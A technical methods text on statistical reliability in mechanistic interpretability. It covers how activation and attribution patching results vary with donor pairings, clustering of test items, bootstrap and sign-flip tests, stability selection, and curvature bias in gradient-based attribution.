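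The choice of attribution method changed the circuits more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG and a second method, relevance patching, produced circuits for the same task with an average overlap of 0.23 for heads and MLP blocks. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Resampling the data with one method can't reveal disagreement between methods.

Frequently selected components didn't always have a large effect on accuracy either. Li and Subramani removed each task's circuit and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing a random set of the same size and mix of component types. On Boolean Logic, most of the same heads and MLP blocks recurred across examples, but removing them lowered accuracy little more than removing the random set did.

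## One patching experiment repeated with four random pairings

In a patching experiment, researchers often choose at random which prompt supplies the activation for which other prompt. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, ran one experiment with four random pairings and got four different lists of significant components.

### The same prompts with different donors

The experiment used Qwen3.6-27B, a 64-layer model, on a task that requires keeping track of objects as they swap places. Each trial patched one component's activation from a donor prompt into a target prompt. Mazaheri read the result three to five layers higher with a Jacobian lens, a tool that converts an intermediate activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The trial's score was how far the patch moved the donor's value up the ranking of tokens, as a fraction of the vocabulary. The vocabulary has 248,320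 tokens, so a trial score of 0.001 is a rise of about 250 places.

Mazaheri tested 42 components on 140 target–donor pairs. The components included the residual stream after a given layer, whole attention and MLP blocks, and single heads in layer 39. A new random seed changed the pairs but not the set of instances. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction within each pairing, 21, 19, 15 and 23 components were significant in the four pairings, but only 14 were significant in all of them.

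Another 12 were significant in some pairings but not in others. Ten of these were single heads in layer 39, with estimated effects of only 0.001 to 0.005 in either direction. The estimates for some of the 42 components were:

| Component | Pairing 1 | Pairing 2 | Pairing 3 | Pairing 4 | Times significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 39 | 0.0382 | 0.0346 | 0.0377 | 0.0505 | 4 |
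| Attention block, layer 39 | 0.0304 | 0.0186 | 0.0164 | 0.0271 | 4 |
| Attention block, layer 48 | 0.0118 | 0.0204 | 0.0226 | 0.0094 | 4 |
| MLP block, layer 39 | −0.0156 | −0.0113 | −0.0148 | −0.0117 | 4 |
| Head 15, layer 39 | 0.0090 | 0.0079 | 0.0058 | 0.0094 | 4 |
| Head 17, layer 39 | 0.0028 | 0.0020 | 0.0012 | 0.0036 | 2 |
| MLP block, layer 42 | 0.0003 | −0.0004 | 0.0035 | 0.0025 | 0 |

The results were stable for the residual stream, whole blocks and a few heads with larger effects. But a component can be significant in every pairing while its estimated effect varies a lot. The largest estimate for the attention block in layer 48 was 2.4 times the smallest. Two pairings ranked this block above the one in layer 39, and the other two ranked it below.

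Most of the 12 unstable components probably have real effects that are too small to detect reliably with 140 pairs. The four lists have 78 entries in total, and a false discovery rate of 5% allows for about four false ones, but the unstable components account for 22 entries.

These components also tended to become significant together. They contributed 7, 5, 1 and 9 entries to the four lists, a standard deviation of 3.4, which is about twice what one would expect if the components changed status independently. One reason is that every component is scored on the same pairs, so an unfavourable set of donors can weaken many scores at once. Another is that the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold becomes stricter when fewer components are significant.

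The list of stable components also depended on how the lens reading was scored. Thirteen components were significant in all four pairings when the score was the logarithm of the rank, and 18 were when it was a log-probability margin.

### What the bootstrap holds fixed

Mazaheri's confidence intervals come from a bootstrap over instances, in which each target keeps the same donor in every resample. The bootstrap therefore cannot show which components would have been significant with a different pairing.

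This doesn't necessarily make the intervals too narrow. When each target has its own randomly chosen donor, an unusual donor changes only one score in 140. That adds to the spread of the scores, which the bootstrap measures. Components near the threshold will still gain or lose significance between pairings, even if every interval is accurate. With about 20 of 42 components significant, the corrected threshold is p = 0.024, or about 2.26 standard errors from zero. A component with a true effect of that size would be significant half the time.

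In a second experiment, Mazaheri patched layer 37 of Gemma-4-31B and measured how much more often the model chose the wrong answer implied by the donor than another wrong answer. The difference was 17.0, 10.7 and 14.0 percentage points in three pairings. These estimates have a standard deviation of 3.2 points, while the bootstrap intervals imply a standard error of about 3.4 points. There are only three estimates, but they show no sign that the intervals missed the variation between pairings.

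Bootstrap intervals are much too narrow when every trial uses the same donor. Suppose a component has no effect on average over all donors, but each donor shifts the scores by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01. Other differences between trials add variation with a standard deviation of 0.02. If all 140 targets use one donor, the pooled score has a true standard error of about 0.010, but a bootstrap over targets gives about 0.0017. The interval is a sixth as wide as it should be and excludes zero about 74% of the time. If each target has its own donor, the true standard error is 0.0019 and the bootstrap estimates it correctly.

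The same problem affects any setting that all the trials share, such as the prompt template or the method of corruption. Running more trials narrows the interval but doesn't reduce the error from the shared setting.

### Keeping only what survives every repetition

The four repetitions are not independent, because every pairing uses the same 140 target prompts. If patching a component happens to have an unusually large effect on those prompts, all four repetitions share that error. Keeping only the components that are significant in every pairing can therefore leave in false positives that independent repetitions would almost always remove.

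The table below compares independent repetitions with repetitions whose estimates correlate at 0.5, as they would if half of the variance came from the shared targets. Each repetition tests a component at the 5% level, with no correction for multiple tests, and the researcher keeps the component only if its effect is significant with the same sign in every repetition. A clear effect has a 90% chance of being significant in any one repetition, and a borderline effect has a 50% chance.

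| Repetitions | False positives, independent | False positives, correlated | Clear effects missed, independent | Clear effects missed, correlated | Borderline effects missed, independent | Borderline effects missed, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 19% | 17% | 75% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.00008% | 0.15% | 34% | 26% | 94% | 80% |
| 10 | almost 0 | 0.01% | 65% | 40% | 99.9% | 91% |

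With four correlated repetitions, the false positive rate is about 1 in 670. Multiplying the rates as if the repetitions were independent would give about 1 in 1.3 million. As the correlation approaches 1, all the rates approach those of a single test. A researcher can estimate this correlation by correlating the targets' scores in one pairing with the same targets' scores in another.

The rule also becomes stricter with every repetition. A fifth pairing could have removed components from Mazaheri's list of 14 but not added any, so calling a component stable means little without knowing the number of repetitions.

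Statisticians have studied this rule as a way of choosing predictors. Bach (2008), in *Bolasso*, applied it to the lasso, a regression method that sets the coefficients of many predictors to exactly zero. Bolasso runs the lasso on m bootstrap samples of n observations and keeps the predictors that it selects in every sample. Under Bach's assumptions, the chance of ending up with the wrong set is at most:

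A₁ m e^(−A₂n) + A₃ (log n) / √n + A₄ (log m) / m

The A's are positive constants. The first term grows with m because each extra sample is another chance to drop a relevant predictor. The last term eventually shrinks with m because each extra sample is also another chance to drop the irrelevant ones. The middle term doesn't depend on m, so only more data can reduce it.

In Bach's simulations, more resamples always seemed to help, because the lasso hardly ever missed a relevant predictor. On real data, requiring a predictor to appear in every sample was sometimes too strict. On a dataset of imported cars, that rule gave a prediction error of 20.7, compared with 8.2 when a predictor had to appear in 90% of the samples and 7.8 for the ordinary lasso.

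### Averaging over pairings

The alternative is to average each target's scores over several donors and run one test on the averages. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give the variance of an average of k correlated repetitions:

variance of the average = V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρV

Here V is the variance of a single repetition and ρ is the correlation between repetitions. If ρ = 0.5, four pairings reduce the standard error by 21% compared with one, and infinitely many would reduce it by only 29%. Reducing it further requires new targets.

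Averaging makes better use of the same runs than the unanimity rule does. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, a 5% test on the average of four pairings misses 2% of clear effects and 30% of borderline ones. At the unanimity rule's false positive rate of 0.15%, which makes the comparison fairer, the test on the average misses 18% of clear effects and 76% of borderline ones, while the unanimity rule misses 26% and 80%. To compute the bootstrap interval, the researcher has to resample whole targets, because the four scores from one target are not independent.

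A researcher who has only the p-values can combine those instead. *P-Values for High-Dimensional Regression* (2008) discusses a method that splits a dataset at random, chooses predictors on one half and tests them on the other. The result can depend so heavily on the split that the paper calls it a "p-value lottery". One remedy is to repeat the split many times and double the median p-value. Suppose five pairings give p-values of 0.004, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20. At the 5% level, the component fails the unanimity rule because of the 0.20, but it passes the median test because twice the median is 0.04. Doubling the median controls the error rate even when the p-values are correlated, provided that each is valid on its own.

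Ritzwoller and Romano (2023), in *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics*, show how much a result can depend on a single random split, which bears on how many pairings are enough. They reanalysed data on 390 political candidates in Sierra Leone, using the lasso to choose among 48 characteristics. The selected model varied with how they divided the data for cross-validation. The two most common results were a model with 14 characteristics and a model with none, each occurring more than 20% of the time.

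In their procedure, the researcher chooses a tolerance and an error rate, then keeps adding random splits to the average until the estimated leftover variation is small enough. If two people run the procedure on the same data, the chance that their results differ by more than the tolerance is approximately the error rate.

The same reasoning gives a rough number of pairings for head 17. Its four estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.001, so two averages, each over about nine pairings, would differ by more than 0.001 only 5% of the time. Averaging over that many pairings would make the result reproducible on these 140 prompts, but would not remove the error from having only 140 prompts.

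### Stability selection

Repeating an analysis on different parts of the data addresses that error more directly. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, propose the following procedure:

1. Draw half of the observations at random, without replacement.
2. Run a selection method on that half and record which variables it picks.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. Keep the variables whose selection frequency is at least π, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

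If the method picks q of p variables on average, the expected number of false selections, E(V), is bounded:

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) p)

For example, a researcher might pick the ten highest-scoring of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on each half of the prompts and keep those selected at least 90% of the time. The expected number of false heads is then at most 100 / (0.8 × 144), or 0.87. The bound is useless when the method selects a large share of the components. With 20 of 42 selected each time, as in Mazaheri's experiment, the bound would be almost 12 false selections.

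The proof assumes that the observations are independent, that the selection method does no worse than random guessing, and that the irrelevant variables are exchangeable, which means that swapping any of them would not change the probabilities of selection. Heads are unlikely to satisfy the last assumption, because an irrelevant head with very noisy scores will get into the top ten more often than one whose scores stay close to zero.

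*Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011) removes the last two assumptions by drawing the halves in pairs that don't overlap. Its bound limits how many rarely selected variables pass the threshold. Suppose a method picks 50 of 1,000 variables and π = 0.6. Of the variables that the method selects less often than average, the procedure keeps on average at most a quarter as many as a single run on half the data. The bound doesn't cover an irrelevant variable that the method selects almost every time. The selection frequency estimates the chance of selection with half the data, which for a weak effect may be much lower than with all of it.

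### One graph pruned many ways

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, adapts stability selection to circuits but varies the analysis settings instead of the data. The method starts with an attribution graph for one prompt and one output token. The nodes include learned features, and the edges carry weights for their direct effects on one another. Two thresholds determine how many nodes and edges remain after pruning. CIRCUS prunes the graph under B combinations of thresholds and gives each edge a frequency:

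s(e) = (number of settings under which edge e survives) / B

Edges with s(e) = 1 form the core circuit. Parekh calls edges "contingent" if they score at least 0.5 but below 1, and "noise" if they score below 0.5. The label "noise" is misleading, because the graph is the same every time and the frequency contains no information about sampling noise. An edge below 0.5 may have a real but small effect on that prompt.

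The choice of settings needs care because, if each setting keeps everything that a stricter one keeps, the core is the same as the strictest setting's result. This happened on all 50 prompts when Parekh used three nested settings on Gemma-2-2B. With nine settings that combined strict node thresholds with loose edge thresholds and vice versa, the core matched a single setting's result on only eight prompts.

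How often an edge survived also largely reflects the size of its weight. Edges that survived all 25 settings had about 70 times the average influence of edges that survived only one. To test whether the core mattered causally, Parekh patched its nodes together on 20 prompts. This shifted the output towards the other prompt's answer by 19.4 logits on average, compared with 1.6 for the same number of nodes with similar influence. The result is evidence that the core matters as a group, but not that each edge in it does.

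The frequencies in these studies answer different questions:

| Frequency | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairings in which a component is significant, from Mazaheri | The donor for each target | The set of instances |
| Share of settings under which an edge survives, from Parekh | The pruning thresholds | The prompt and its attribution graph |
| Share of subsamples in which a variable is selected, from Meinshausen and Bühlmann | The half of the data in use | The full dataset and the analysis settings |

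An edge can therefore survive every pruning setting on one prompt and have no effect on another. Parekh used many prompts but built a separate core for each, so the frequencies don't show whether the same edges recur. A researcher could test this by building a graph for each of many independently drawn prompts and counting how often an edge belongs to the core.

Where possible, it is better to vary several things between repetitions than to repeat the analysis many times while varying only one. Bouthillier and colleagues tested this by training models repeatedly on five tasks. When they changed only the random initial weights, even 100 runs estimated average performance no more precisely than about two fully independent repetitions. Also changing the data split and the other random parts of training made the estimate more precise without extra computation. The equivalent in a patching experiment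 is to draw new targets and new donors for each repetition.

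## 240 test items drawn from twelve pairs

Scores from the same prompt, template or pair of prompts tend to be high or low together. Counting them as separate trials makes confidence intervals too narrow and p-values too small. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) patched attention heads on 240 test items built from twelve pairs of demographic groups, and based the main conclusions on the twelve pairs rather than the individual items.

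### Patching one group's identity into another

The experiment used Mistral-7B, a small open model. Each prompt described a survey respondent by two attributes, such as an age group and a political party, and asked an opinion question. Robbani patched activations from a prompt about one group, the donor, into a prompt about another. The score is the distance between the model's predicted answers and the donor group's real survey answers before the patch, minus the distance after it, so a positive score means the patch moved the prediction closer to the real answers. Each combination of attributes had 12 pairs of groups and 20 questions per pair, for a total of 240 test items. As a control, Robbani patched a single head chosen at random.

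One test involved patching head 16 in layer 11, which Robbani had singled out because its activations reflect real differences of opinion between groups. On the groups that combine race and religion, patching this head moved predictions in the wrong direction and did worse than the control in all twelve pairs (p = 1/4096).

Another experiment patched all 32 heads in layer 11 on the groups that combine age and party. This moved 59% of the items in the right direction, compared with 32% for the control. Treating the items as independent gives p = 0.0027, but using pairs as the units gives p = 0.019. The pair-level result was not significant after a Holm correction for 24 tests, whose strictest threshold is 0.0021.

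### The sign-flip test

The pair-level p-values come from a sign-flip test:

1. Subtract the control's score from the patch's score on every item, and average the 20 differences within each pair. This leaves 12 numbers.
2. Compute the mean of the 12 numbers.
3. Flip the signs of the 12 numbers in every possible combination and recompute the mean each time. There are 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, including the original.
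4. The one-sided p-value is the share of combinations whose mean is at least as large as the observed one.

If the patch has no effect and the noise is symmetric around zero, each pair's average is as likely to have had the opposite sign, so all 4,096 combinations of signs are equally likely.

Suppose there are only four pairs, with averages of 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and −0.01. The observed mean is 0.02. Of the 16 combinations of signs, only the original and the all-positive one have a mean at least that large, so p = 2/16 = 0.125. An ordinary sign test on three positives out of four gives 5/16, or 0.31, because it ignores that the negative average is the smallest in magnitude.

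When all the averages have the same sign, no other combination of signs has a mean as extreme in that direction. With G pairs, the smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/2ᴳ, or 2/2ᴳ for a two-sided test, as in an ordinary sign test. This limit is the same whether each pair has 20 questions or 2,000. A two-sided test needs at least ten pairs to reach the threshold of 0.0021.

Software can list every combination of sign flips when there are few units. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a library for comparing language models that does this for up to 12 units and draws random sign flips for larger samples.

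The 1/4096 for head 16 is one-sided. Since the effect went against the direction of interest, the two-sided value of 0.0005 is fairer, and it is still below 0.0021. Robbani repeated the experiment on the same pairs and questions and got a two-sided p-value of 0.005. The effect was still harmful on average, but at least one pair must have moved the other way, because twelve matching signs would have given 0.0005 again.

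The test also requires the pairs to be independent. Robbani's data contain only 18 age-and-party groups, but twelve pairs would need 24 to avoid repeats, so some groups must appear in more than one pair. That experiment may therefore have fewer than twelve independent units.

### How much 240 items are worth

The design effect measures how much correlation within clusters inflates the variance of a mean. A cluster here is a set of scores with a common source, such as the 20 items from one pair. If every cluster has m items and any two items in a cluster have a correlation of ρ, then:

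design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 items per pair and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 240 items carry as much information about the mean as 240 / 6.7, or about 36, independent items. The true standard error is √6.7 ≈ 2.6 times the one from the usual formula. A researcher who ignores this will call an effect significant whenever the mean is more than about 0.76 true standard errors from zero, which happens 45% of the time when there is no effect.

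| Correlation within pairs | Design effect | Equivalent independent items | False positive rate of a nominal 5% test on items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 240 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 123 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 83 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 36 | 45% |
| 1 | 20 | 12 | 66% |

Asking more questions about the same pairs hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.3, doubling the questions to 40 per pair raises the equivalent number of independent items only from 36 to 38, and no number of questions can raise it above 12 / 0.3 = 40. Doubling the number of pairs while keeping 20 questions per pair raises the equivalent number to 72. Robbani therefore identifies the number of pairs as the limit that follow-up work has to overcome.

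Robbani's results suggest a correlation well below 0.3 in at least one case. On groups that combine race and political ideology, patching layer 11 gave a t statistic of 4.55 over items and 3.22 over pairs. Both statistics divide the same mean by a standard error, so the square of their ratio, 2.0, estimates the design effect. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.05, although twelve pairs give only a rough estimate.

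Even so, the choice of unit changed the conclusions. In another experiment, Robbani patched each of the model's 32 layers in turn and tested the layer with the largest t statistic. To correct for picking the best of 32, Robbani recorded the largest t across all layers in every sign flip. The best layer was significant for four of the six combinations of attributes when items were the units, but for none when pairs were the units, where the lowest p-value was 0.066. Correlation within pairs accounts for only part of this change, because a t statistic based on 12 values also varies more by chance than one based on 240.

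Pairs can still provide clear evidence when the researcher tests fewer hypotheses. Robbani had chosen layer 11 before the layer-by-layer experiment. The pair-level test of that layer gave p = 0.0020 for race and political ideology, which passes a Bonferroni correction for the 12 tests of layers chosen in advance.

### Clustered errors in model evaluations

Benchmarks for language models often contain clusters too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error for them. Apart from a negligible correction, the formula is:

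SE = (1/n) × √(Σ Dₖ²)

Here n is the number of questions, and Dₖ is the sum of the deviations from the overall mean in cluster k. If two questions in a cluster are each 0.1 above the mean, they contribute 0.2² = 0.04 to the sum of Dₖ², while two independent questions would contribute 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If one is 0.1 above the mean and the other 0.1 below, they contribute nothing.

Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM contains 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages each. Squaring the ratio of the two standard errors gives the design effect:

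| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered SE / ordinary SE | Design effect | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | about 2,900 |

The MGSM figures imply a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of the same problem, so 0.3 is realistic for some data. The values in the table vary, however, so researchers should estimate the correlation from their own scores.

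### Ten runs of each prompt

The most common form of clustering in evaluations is several sampled runs of the same prompt. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured how similar such runs are. They ran models with search tools up to 64 times on each question and computed the intraclass correlation:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b² is the variance between questions and σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same question. The ICC is the ρ in the design effect. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of tasks that require reasoning and tools, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which requires models to combine facts from several documents.

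Suppose a researcher runs each of 100 prompts ten times. With an ICC of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 1,000 results are equivalent to about 270 independent ones, and treating them all as independent would give a false positive rate of 31%. With an ICC of 0.77, they are equivalent to about 125. In an ordinary patching experiment, the ten scores for a prompt are identical, so the ICC is 1 and the 1,000 results are equivalent to 100.

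The remedy is to average the ten runs for each prompt and compute the standard error from the 100 averages. Miller warns that a standard error pooled over all the answers is wrong because answers to the same question are not independent. Mustahsan and colleagues nevertheless print a pooled formula that divides by the total number of runs. For 50 questions with 64 runs each and an ICC of 0.5, it gives a standard error almost six times too small. Their later formula is correct:

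variance of the mean = σ_b² / n + σ_w² / (nT)

Here n is the number of questions and T is the number of runs per question. Increasing T shrinks only the second term, so for a fixed total number of runs, using as many different questions as possible gives the lowest standard error. When the variance between questions is five times the variance between runs, 100 questions with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten questions with 40 runs each.

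Repeated runs are still useful when new prompts are scarce. In an example from Miller, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Running each question ten times instead of once reduces the variance of the mean score by 60%, and infinitely many runs would reduce it by 67%.

A single ICC can hide two kinds of variation. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) notes that an agent can complete a run without genuinely attempting the task, for example by running the wrong specialist model, so it reports one ICC for all runs and another for genuine attempts only. Both are necessary because excluding failed attempts selects runs by their outcome, which can bias the estimate.

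### Cluster and hierarchical bootstraps

A cluster bootstrap resamples whole clusters. For Robbani's data, each resample would contain 12 pairs drawn with replacement, each with all 20 of its items. When clusters are the same size, this is the same as bootstrapping the 12 pair averages. When sizes differ, the number of items varies between resamples. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, points out that a few very large clusters can appear several times in one resample and not at all in another.

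A hierarchical bootstrap resamples at more than one level. It draws pairs with replacement, then questions with replacement within each chosen pair. Neuroscientists use it because they often record many neurons in each animal. In *Quantification of the effect of hemodynamic occlusion in two-photon imaging*, the researchers averaged the trials for each neuron, then resampled the imaging sites and the neurons within the chosen sites. If several sites came from one mouse, a claim about mice in general would also require resampling the mice before the sites.

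For a simple mean, resampling questions within each resampled pair is usually unnecessary and makes the interval too wide. A pair's average already contains the noise from its 20 questions, and resampling the questions adds that noise again. This widens the interval by about 5% if the correlation between questions in the same pair is 0.3, and by about 40% if there is no correlation. Keeping the pairs fixed and resampling only the questions is a more serious mistake if the claim is about pairs in general, because it leaves out the variation between pairs.

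Li and colleagues resample unique matched pairs of inputs, and detect duplicates by comparing the token sequences. When they ask a question in both directions about the same evidence, they keep both versions in one cluster. In some tests, they replace a head's output with a random draw and repeat this 12 times. They average the 12 results for each input before computing the main score, and report the spread between draws separately as simulation error.

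They give no interval for the three fixed symbol orders, each of which provides only one unique pair, although the experiment evaluated up to 96 rows for each input. Bootstrapping 96 copies of one score would give an interval of zero width, which excludes zero unless the score is exactly zero. Their selection method beat a simpler one by 0.030 in one fixed order and by 0.039 in the random order, where the interval was 0.015 to 0.065. That interval was computed with the selected heads held fixed, so it doesn't include the uncertainty from choosing them.

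### Which level to resample

The resampling unit should be whatever would be new if another researcher tested the same claim:

| Claim about the component's average effect | What to resample | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| On this prompt, over the model's random sampling | Runs | The prompt |
| On new questions about these twelve pairs of groups | Questions within each pair | The pairs |
| On new pairs of groups of the same kind | Whole pairs | The template and the model |
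| On new ways of wording the task | Whole templates | The model |

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) makes the narrowest kind of claim, because it compares AI coding agents on a single task, with 52 runs for each pairing. That is enough to measure the variation between runs on this task, but all the runs count as one cluster for a claim about coding tasks in general.

Sometimes data are clustered in two overlapping ways. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested whether a model that repeats the same answer is more likely to be right. In the study, 53 people ran models on overlapping sets of questions and drew 50 answers to each. Ding reduced the 265,000 answers to 5,300 rows, one for each combination of person, question and condition. Two rows may be related because the same person wrote the prompts or because they concern the same question.

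For one result, whether the 95% interval included zero depended on which unit Ding resampled. On a set of difficult science questions, asking the model to reason step by step raised the correlation between agreement and correctness by 0.123. The interval ran from −0.030 to 0.265 when Ding resampled people and then questions within each person's set, and from 0.016 to 0.238 when Ding resampled questions alone. The narrower interval does not account for differences between people's prompts, and the wider one does not fully account for questions that several people shared. In Ding's main comparison, the correlation was lower for GPT-4.1 than for its smaller version, and both intervals excluded zero.

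Patching data often have the same structure, because a researcher may use the same names or questions in every template. If an interval excludes zero under one choice of unit but not the other, the evidence for a general effect is weak. Agreement between the two intervals is reassuring, but neither fully accounts for both sources of variation.

### Too few clusters

Percentile bootstrap intervals are too narrow in small samples, and for a cluster bootstrap the relevant sample size is the number of clusters. With 12 clusters of equal size, normally distributed cluster averages and no true effect, a 95% interval excludes zero about 9% of the time, however many items each cluster contains. A t interval computed from the cluster averages is safer if those averages are roughly normal. If they are only symmetric, the sign-flip test is an alternative.

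Binary outcomes make the problem harder. Bowyer and colleagues simulated right-or-wrong answers to clustered questions and found that intervals from clustered standard errors like Miller's also had the wrong coverage in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size they tried. But that model assumed success rates were generated the same way as in the simulation, so it may do less well on real data.

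*In-Context Fixation* (2026) studied prompts whose worked examples carry misleading labels. Patching three attention layers in Pythia-1B restored about 97% of the probability that the model had lost, with a cluster-bootstrap interval from 84% to 112%. The paper warns that intervals from 10 to 20 clusters may be slightly too narrow. Doubling the width of this one would still leave its lower end near 70%, but the warning would matter much more for an interval that barely excludes zero.

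The total number of clusters can also be misleading when only a few of them have the property under study. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) simulated 24 clusters, of which only two received a treatment. In the worst case, one type of bootstrap gave a false positive almost 28% of the time. Robbani's design avoids this problem because every pair receives both the patch and the control. But a researcher who compares a head's effect on 22 templates of one kind and two of another has only two clusters for estimating one side of the comparison. Writing more templates of the rare kind would improve the estimate far more than filling the existing two with new names.

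## Scores that agree across trials and are still wrong

The pooled score, its interval and sign consistency can't reveal an error that is the same in every trial. A narrow interval and unanimous signs may mean that the measurement of a component's effect is accurate, or that it is wrong in the same way each time.

### Random error and bias

Random error differs from trial to trial and tends to cancel in an average. Bias is what would remain after endlessly many trials: the gap between the average score and the quantity the researcher wants to know. For n independent trials with standard deviation σ:

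average squared error of the pooled score = bias² + σ² / n

More trials shrink only the second term. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the method overstates the effect by 0.1 on average. The 95% interval then contains the true effect about 83% of the time with 25 trials, 48% with 100 and only 2% with 400, because it narrows around the wrong value.

Bias can enter at two points. An attribution patching score may differ systematically from the effect that activation patching would measure, and even an exactly measured effect may have a different cause from the one the researcher claims.

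### A gradient with the wrong sign in every trial

Suppose a head's activation is a single number, a, which affects the logit difference along two paths. The direct path contributes −0.2a. The indirect path runs through a later component, which contributes 0 when a is below 0, 3a when a is between 0 and 1, and 3 when a is above 1. Outside the range from 0 to 1, this component is saturated, so small changes in a don't change its contribution.

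On these prompts, a is always below 0 in the corrupted run and above 1 in the clean run. Attribution patching uses the gradient on the corrupted run. The later component's output doesn't change with a there, so the gradient is −0.2 and comes only from the direct path.

| Trial | Corrupted a | Clean a | Attribution patching | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 2 | −0.6 | +2.4 |
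| 2 | −2 | 2 | −0.8 | +2.2 |
| 3 | −1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | +2.5 |
| 4 | −2 | 3 | −1.0 | +2.0 |
| 5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −0.6 | +2.4 |

The estimates have a mean of −0.70, a sign consistency of 1.0 and a t interval from −0.95 to −0.45, but the true mean effect is +2.30. Taking the gradient on the clean run would give the same five estimates, because the later component is flat there too, so agreement between the two versions of the method does not show that the estimates are correct.

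### Known failures of attribution patching

Saturation was one of two failures that *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identified in Pythia models. It occurs in attention, where a head turns its scores for the tokens into weights that add up to 1. When a weight is close to 0 or 1, its gradient is almost zero, even if the patch would change the weight completely. The paper's remedy is to recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network.

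The second failure is cancellation. Suppose a component's direct effect is +5.0 and its indirect effect through later layers is −4.5, for a total of +0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total falls to +0.05, and at 20% it falls to −0.4. Kramár and colleagues repeat the estimate with the gradient through one layer at a time set to zero, then average the absolute values. This recovers some important components but discards the sign, so researchers can't use it to compute sign consistency.

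Kramár and colleagues found that cancellation tends to depend on the prompt pair, and that their remedy helped less when they averaged over many pairs. Averaging therefore removes some of the error from cancellation, as it does with random error, but it does not remove the error from saturation if saturation affects every prompt, as in the example.

Whole layers can be harder to approximate than single heads. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution patching with activation patching on 100 IOI prompt pairs. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006, so attribution patching's estimates were almost useless. One likely reason is that layer normalisation rescales activations by their own spread, which breaks the straight-line assumption. The paper's alternative, relevance patching, treats the scaling factor and certain other quantities as constants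 in the backward pass. It raised the correlation to 0.956, although the gains for attention outputs were smaller.

### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to curvature, meaning that the gradient changes as the activation moves from one run's value to the other's. If δ is the change in the activation, g the gradient at the start and H the matrix of second derivatives, then:

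true effect = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Attribution patching keeps only the first term, and the correction adds the second. Suppose an activation is a single number that changes by 1.5. The gradient starts at 0.4 and initially rises by 0.8 per unit. The first term is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 and the second is ½ × 0.8 × 1.5² = 0.9, so the corrected estimate is 1.5.

The matrix H would be enormous, but the correction needs only its product with δ, which takes one extra backward pass. In the reported timings, the corrected method took just under three times as long as plain attribution patching.

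The relevant curvature is that of the rest of the network, which Zhang and Wang found to be 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the patched component itself. The two were almost uncorrelated, and correcting with the component's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

When δ is large, one step can overshoot. A multi-step version divides the change into equal steps and recomputes both terms at the start of each. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

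| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction works very well in some settings but leaves large errors in others. On factual recall, the five-step error was at least 32% in all five models. Curvature may not be the only cause. For a single head, averaging the gradient over enough points between the two activations should converge on the exact patching effect. But on IOI in Pythia-410M, the error was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35, which suggests some other discrepancy between the estimate and the direct measurement.

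Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, the size of the second term divided by the size of the first. In the example above, it is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. A score near or above 1 means curvature could drastically change the estimate or reverse its sign. In a test on Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components. These included 89% of the components with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The score is therefore useful for choosing which components to check, but not for rejecting them.

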